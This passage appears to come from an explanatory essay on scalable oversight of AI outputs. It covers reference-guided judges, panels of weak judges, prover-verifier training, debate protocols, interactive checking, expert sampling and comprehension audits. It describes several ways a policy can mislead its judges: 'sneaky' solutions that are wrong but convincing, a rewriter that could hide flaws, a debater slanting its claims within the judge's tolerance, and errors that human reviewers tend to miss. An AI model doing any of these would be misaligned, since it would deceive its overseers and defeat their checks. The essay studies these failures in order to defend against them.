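| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The judges did little better than chance at grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves, but much better when given a reference. For items with a fixed answer, a good reference can help more than a stronger judge. Qwen2.5-7B with human references could judge the same answers better than GPT-4o without them, although it had solved only 46% of the finance questions and GPT-4o 68%.

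When no outside reference exists, Lin and colleagues suggest using the judge's own answer as the reference. The judge's accuracy is then easier to predict because it depends more closely on whether the judge can do the task. But a weaker judge most needs help with the questions it can't answer, and its own answers to those are usually wrong. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers to such questions, its kappa was 0.30 without a reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference.

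A wrong reference can be worse for a judge than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues edited correct references so that they led to a different final answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with correct human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. A reference taken from another question did no harm compared with having none (0.50). The wrong references mostly made judges reject correct answers, so a policy trained on those verdicts would lose reward for answering correctly.

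When the researchers checked the 40 original MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, they found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15. A person has to check each reference but doesn't have to write it. References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed gave a kappa of 0.61, close to the 0.69 for human-written references.

A judge may also ignore a correct reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. The study used swapped answers to factual questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary references. The risk is probably highest for recent facts. If a vendor ended support for a product last month, an older judge may override the reference with outdated information. An evaluator can test for this by changing a figure in both the reference and the output, and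 checking that the judge still accepts the output.

References can also help with open-ended requests, though less. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open judges averaged 72.3% accuracy with a standard prompt and no reference. Adding a reference to that kind of prompt raised accuracy to 74.0%, and a prompt that told the judge to match answers against the reference raised it to 77.7%. The smaller judges came closer to the much larger ones. However, an open-ended request has many good answers, and a judge may penalize a good answer that differs from the reference.

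Each finance question took about an hour to write, answer and verify. One reference answer can be used to judge thousands of attempts at the same task, so the time needed depends on the number of prompts, not outputs. But a reference answer can't help where nobody knows the answer. The company in the database example could supply the correct latency figures for item 5, but it has no reference answer for whether the script ever loses data (item 7).

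### Combining several weak judges

A group of judges can be more accurate than any one of them if they make different mistakes. Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combines 33 open models, each with up to 72 billion parameters. In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, and Weaver chose one of the 100.

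| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest average score from ten leading scoring models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect judge | 91.9% |

A simple average gives a bad judge as much influence as a good one. Weaver discards the worst judges and weights the others by their estimated accuracy. It needs gold labels for only about 1% of the data, to estimate p, the share of answers that are right. It works out the judges' error rates from how often they agree. If two judges make independent errors, then

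share that both accept = p × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR₁) × (1 − TNR₂)

Three judges give three equations of this kind, plus one for each judge's acceptance rate. These are enough to solve for all three judges' TPRs and TNRs, as long as the judges are better than chance.

Shared errors make the result wrong. Suppose half of the outputs are good, and three judges each have a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 60%. Their errors on good outputs are independent, but they all accept the same 40% of the bad ones. Any two judges then both accept 52% of the outputs, compared with 40% if all their errors were independent. In the equations, extra agreement counts as higher accuracy, so they give a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 80%. Combining the judges also catches no more bad outputs than using one. All three accept 40% of the bad outputs, whereas with independent errors they would all accept only 6%.

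In the Weaver experiments, each added judge helped less than the last, which the researchers attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. The experiments are also limited in two other ways as evidence about rubrics. Weaver had 100 answers per question and only needed to rank a correct one first, whereas a rubric judge must accept or reject a single output. The largest judges were also about the same size as the policy, so the experiments did not clearly test weaker judges.

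Results are mixed on whether a panel of judges deciding by simple majority beats its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, it didn't. On one set of questions, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time. On another set, the judges were right only 90.9% of the time even when all nine agreed. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, even when the researchers set the weights using the correct answers.

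In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it beat every individual judge. A panel probably does best when its members are about equally accurate, because otherwise the worse judges can outvote the best one.

A panel of judges gains more from different models than from different prompts. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five small open models to six frontier ones. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of general questions, compared with 93.3% for three frontier models alone. On safety questions, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

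An evaluator could therefore start with three to five judges from different model families and use gold labels to compare the panel's accuracy with that of its best member. Combining judges is most likely to help when each one misses different things, as may happen in a long report with scattered citations. Expertise items are likely to benefit least, because every judge may lack the same knowledge.

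### Training the policy to write for a weaker reader

Instead of improving the judge, a developer can train the policy to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They called the policy the "prover" and alternated between two kinds of training:

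1. A small judge learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds and the known answers.
2. The larger policy practiced two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned the most for solutions that were right and convinced the judge, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that were wrong and convinced the judge.

The sneaky solutions taught the judge to catch subtle errors, and the judge's improvement pushed the helpful policy to write more clearly. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The researchers were surprised that solutions that were clear to a small model were also clear to people.

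Training only for correct answers gave the highest accuracy, but people found the solutions hard to evaluate. The policy that produced clearer solutions was less accurate, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by leaving the policy unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. Accuracy did not fall and the solutions seemed clearer, but the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers. The second model could repair or hide a flaw in the original solution, so the judge needs some assurance that the rewrite makes the same argument.

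Kirchner's method requires known answers during training. For a rubric item without them, a developer has to hope that clear writing learned on tasks with known answers carries over. The sneaky role may be more immediately useful, since it produces wrong outputs that convince a particular judge. These outputs are a harder test of the judge than errors planted by people.

An evaluator who can't train the policy can still prompt it to cite its evidence. For item 5, the prompt could require the log file and run number next to every latency figure. A judge with the logs can then look up each figure and easily spot a missing or false reference.

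### Debate and critique

In a debate, two capable models argue and a weaker judge decides:

1. The evaluator asks a question with two possible answers, such as whether the script can lose an order.
2. One model argues for each answer.
3. The models reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Proponents of debate hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one, and that the models will narrow their dispute to a point the judge can settle. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Critique is simpler than both because one model points out a flaw and the judge checks only that flaw.

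*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) was an early large test in which both the judges and the debaters were models. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the researchers warn that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant often argues for a wrong answer. Judges with debate did not clearly outperform judges who answered alone without the source text, or match judges who could read it, as the researchers had hoped.

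Debate looks most useful when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. Kirchner and colleagues point out that most of the successful experiments used questions about a fictional story, with arguments consisting mainly of verified quotations from it. The debaters were in effect searching the text for the judge. However, in an early experiment with human debaters and this kind of question, debate did not make judges with little time more accurate. The evidence is weaker when the judge can see everything but the debaters reason better. In the programming debates described earlier, judges often ran only the test cases that a debater had chosen.

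This makes debate a reasonable choice for a rubric item like "Each cited source supports its sentence". One model can look for a source that doesn't support its sentence and quote it, so the judge only has to read two passages. Debate helps less with item 7, unless the critic can produce a sequence of events that loses an order. A program could then run that sequence.

The result also depends on how much weaker the judge is. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight varies with the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. A debate that works with today's policy may therefore fail with the next one. An evaluator can test the whole debate, including the debaters, on the same ladder of policies used to test a single judge.

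### What the theory of debate guarantees

In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate that lets a judge check a computation far too long for the judge to carry out. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe it in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the task has to be a sequence of small steps, some of which require a human judgment. Debater A claims that the final answer is probably yes, and debater B disputes this.

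1. At each step, A states the probability that the result of the step is 1.
2. The two debaters generate a random number that neither controls, which turns A's probability into a 0 or a 1.
3. B can stop the debate by claiming that A's probability is wrong.
4. If B does so, the judge samples that one step many times and compares the results with A's number. A loses if the difference is too large, and otherwise wins.
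5. If B never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

The judge examines at most one step, no matter how many there are. The protocol requires the final answer to be stable, as measured by a number K, which is large if small changes to individual steps can change the final answer a lot. In the version that Holland and colleagues give, the judge takes 192 × d² × log₂ 100 samples of the disputed step, where d is 150 × K, rounded up. Even if K is only 1, this comes to about 29 million samples. If the step requires a human judgment, each sample is an independent answer to the same question. The formula shows that the judge's work need not grow with the length of the argument, but nobody could run this version with human judges because it requires so many answers.

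The guarantee also defines a correct answer by human judgment, so if people are consistently wrong about a step, the debate will reproduce their mistake. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to the theory in 2025 to study when such debates still work despite obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate.

Holland and colleagues raise a different problem that remains even if the debaters are honest and the verdict is correct. A debater usually has many true claims to choose from, and can pick and arrange them to influence what else the judge believes. In the protocol above, the judge has to tolerate small differences from A's stated probabilities, about 0.17 percentage points if K is 1. A can slant every number by less than that and still win. A can convey very little through each slanted number, but the total can grow in proportion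 to the number of rounds.

Suppose a debater correctly argues that the script can lose orders, but all its examples involve one vendor's database. The judge gets item 7 right, but may then view that vendor less favorably when deciding whether the report recommends the best option. Using a new judge with no memory of the debate for each item would prevent this. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a consistent slant across several rounds, which limits the possible bias but gives the judge more work.

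A judge can also question the policy directly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a judge that checks one small part of a claim at a time. The judge rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the policy replies, so requests for clarification don't count. Picking a requirement at random is one way to ensure that a check has this chance.

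Adding checks catches more false claims, but it also makes a true claim more likely to fail one by mistake. The table assumes that a true claim passes each check 97% of the time, and that the judge's chance of accepting a false claim must be at most 5%.

| Chance that one check exposes a false claim | Checks needed | Chance that a true claim passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 86% |
| 30% | 9 | 76% |
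| 10% | 29 | 41% |

This kind of questioning is therefore practical only if each check is fairly likely to expose a problem. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a similar exchange with models on difficult exam questions, unrevised answers were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

Bowkis and colleagues say that debate also doesn't solve the problem of arguments that share a false assumption. It is therefore a poor fit for broad items such as "The best option is recommended". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

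### Paying experts to check a sample

If no judge can verify an item, experts can check a random sample of outputs. For example, an engineer might review 2% of the migration scripts that the policy writes each month to decide whether they could lose data. Each review would take an hour and cost $150.

| Scripts per month | Reviewed | Cost | 95% range for the failure rate, if 10% of the reviewed scripts fail | Upper limit, if none fail |
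|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | $1,500 | 2–40% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 200 | $30,000 | 7–15% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | $300,000 | 9–11% | 0.15% |

The precision depends on the number of scripts the engineer reviews, not the percentage, so a fixed rule such as 2% gives too few reviews for a small company and possibly too many for a large one. At about $10 per label, as in RuVerBench, 200 reviews would cost about $2,000. Reviews of an easier item cost far less.

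Sampling measures the failure rate but misses most of the failures. If 1,000 of 10,000 scripts are faulty, reviewing 200 at random will find about 20 of them, and customers will receive the other 980.

A judge that failed its test can still help choose which scripts the experts read. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 50%, and 10% of the scripts are faulty. About 36% of the scripts it rejects will be faulty, so experts who review 100 rejected scripts will find about 36 faulty ones, compared with about 10 in a random sample of the same size. The evaluator still needs a random sample to estimate the failure rate. If the 200 reviews are split equally between rejected scripts and a random sample, and the estimate uses only the random sample, its range widens from 7–15% to about 6–17%.

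These ranges account only for chance, not for the experts' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when a policy trains on human approval, its remaining errors will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. If the company can afford two groups of experts, one should therefore review the policy's work and the other should give the approval that trains it.

### Reporting an item as unverified

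Often there is no money for experts, or the experts can't decide either. The evaluator can then leave the item in the rubric and report that nobody verified it. In the earlier example of a report on home heating, the item on the subsidy rate had a weight of 4 out of 10. If a report passes everything else and nobody can check the rate, the evaluator can publish its score as a range from 0.6 to 1.0.

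Dropping the item gives the same report a perfect score of 6 out of 6. A comparison of scores would then show no difference between a policy that gets the rate right and one that invents it. Dropping an item from a published score makes sense only if the requirement doesn't matter much or another item covers it.

A training reward is different because it needs a single number. If the judge accepts most failures, its verdicts can teach the policy to produce more of them, so leaving the item out of the reward is usually safer. But the policy then earns no reward for meeting the requirement, and training may make it worse at this item while improving it on items that still earn points. An expert can check for this by reviewing samples of outputs from before and after training. With 200 outputs in each sample, a rise in the failure rate from 10% to about 17% would be just distinguishable from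 chance.

### Testing whether the experts understand the work

Expert approval also means little if the experts no longer understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues worry about this in AI research, and they expect the volume of work to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

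In a *comprehension audit*, proposed in October 2026, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it. As in a thesis defense, they have to explain the work, and they can't use AI to do it. They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, but good familiarity with the findings and analysis is enough. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.

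If the group fails, it must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the group would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. The proposal has not been tried yet, so there is no evidence on how many problems such audits would find. A person may also fluently explain work that contains an error, especially if they learned the explanation from the model that produced the work.

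A company could use a small version of this for item 7. Before counting an engineer's approval as a gold label, it could ask the engineer to explain, without AI, what the script does when an order changes while being copied, since an engineer who can't answer has not verified the item.
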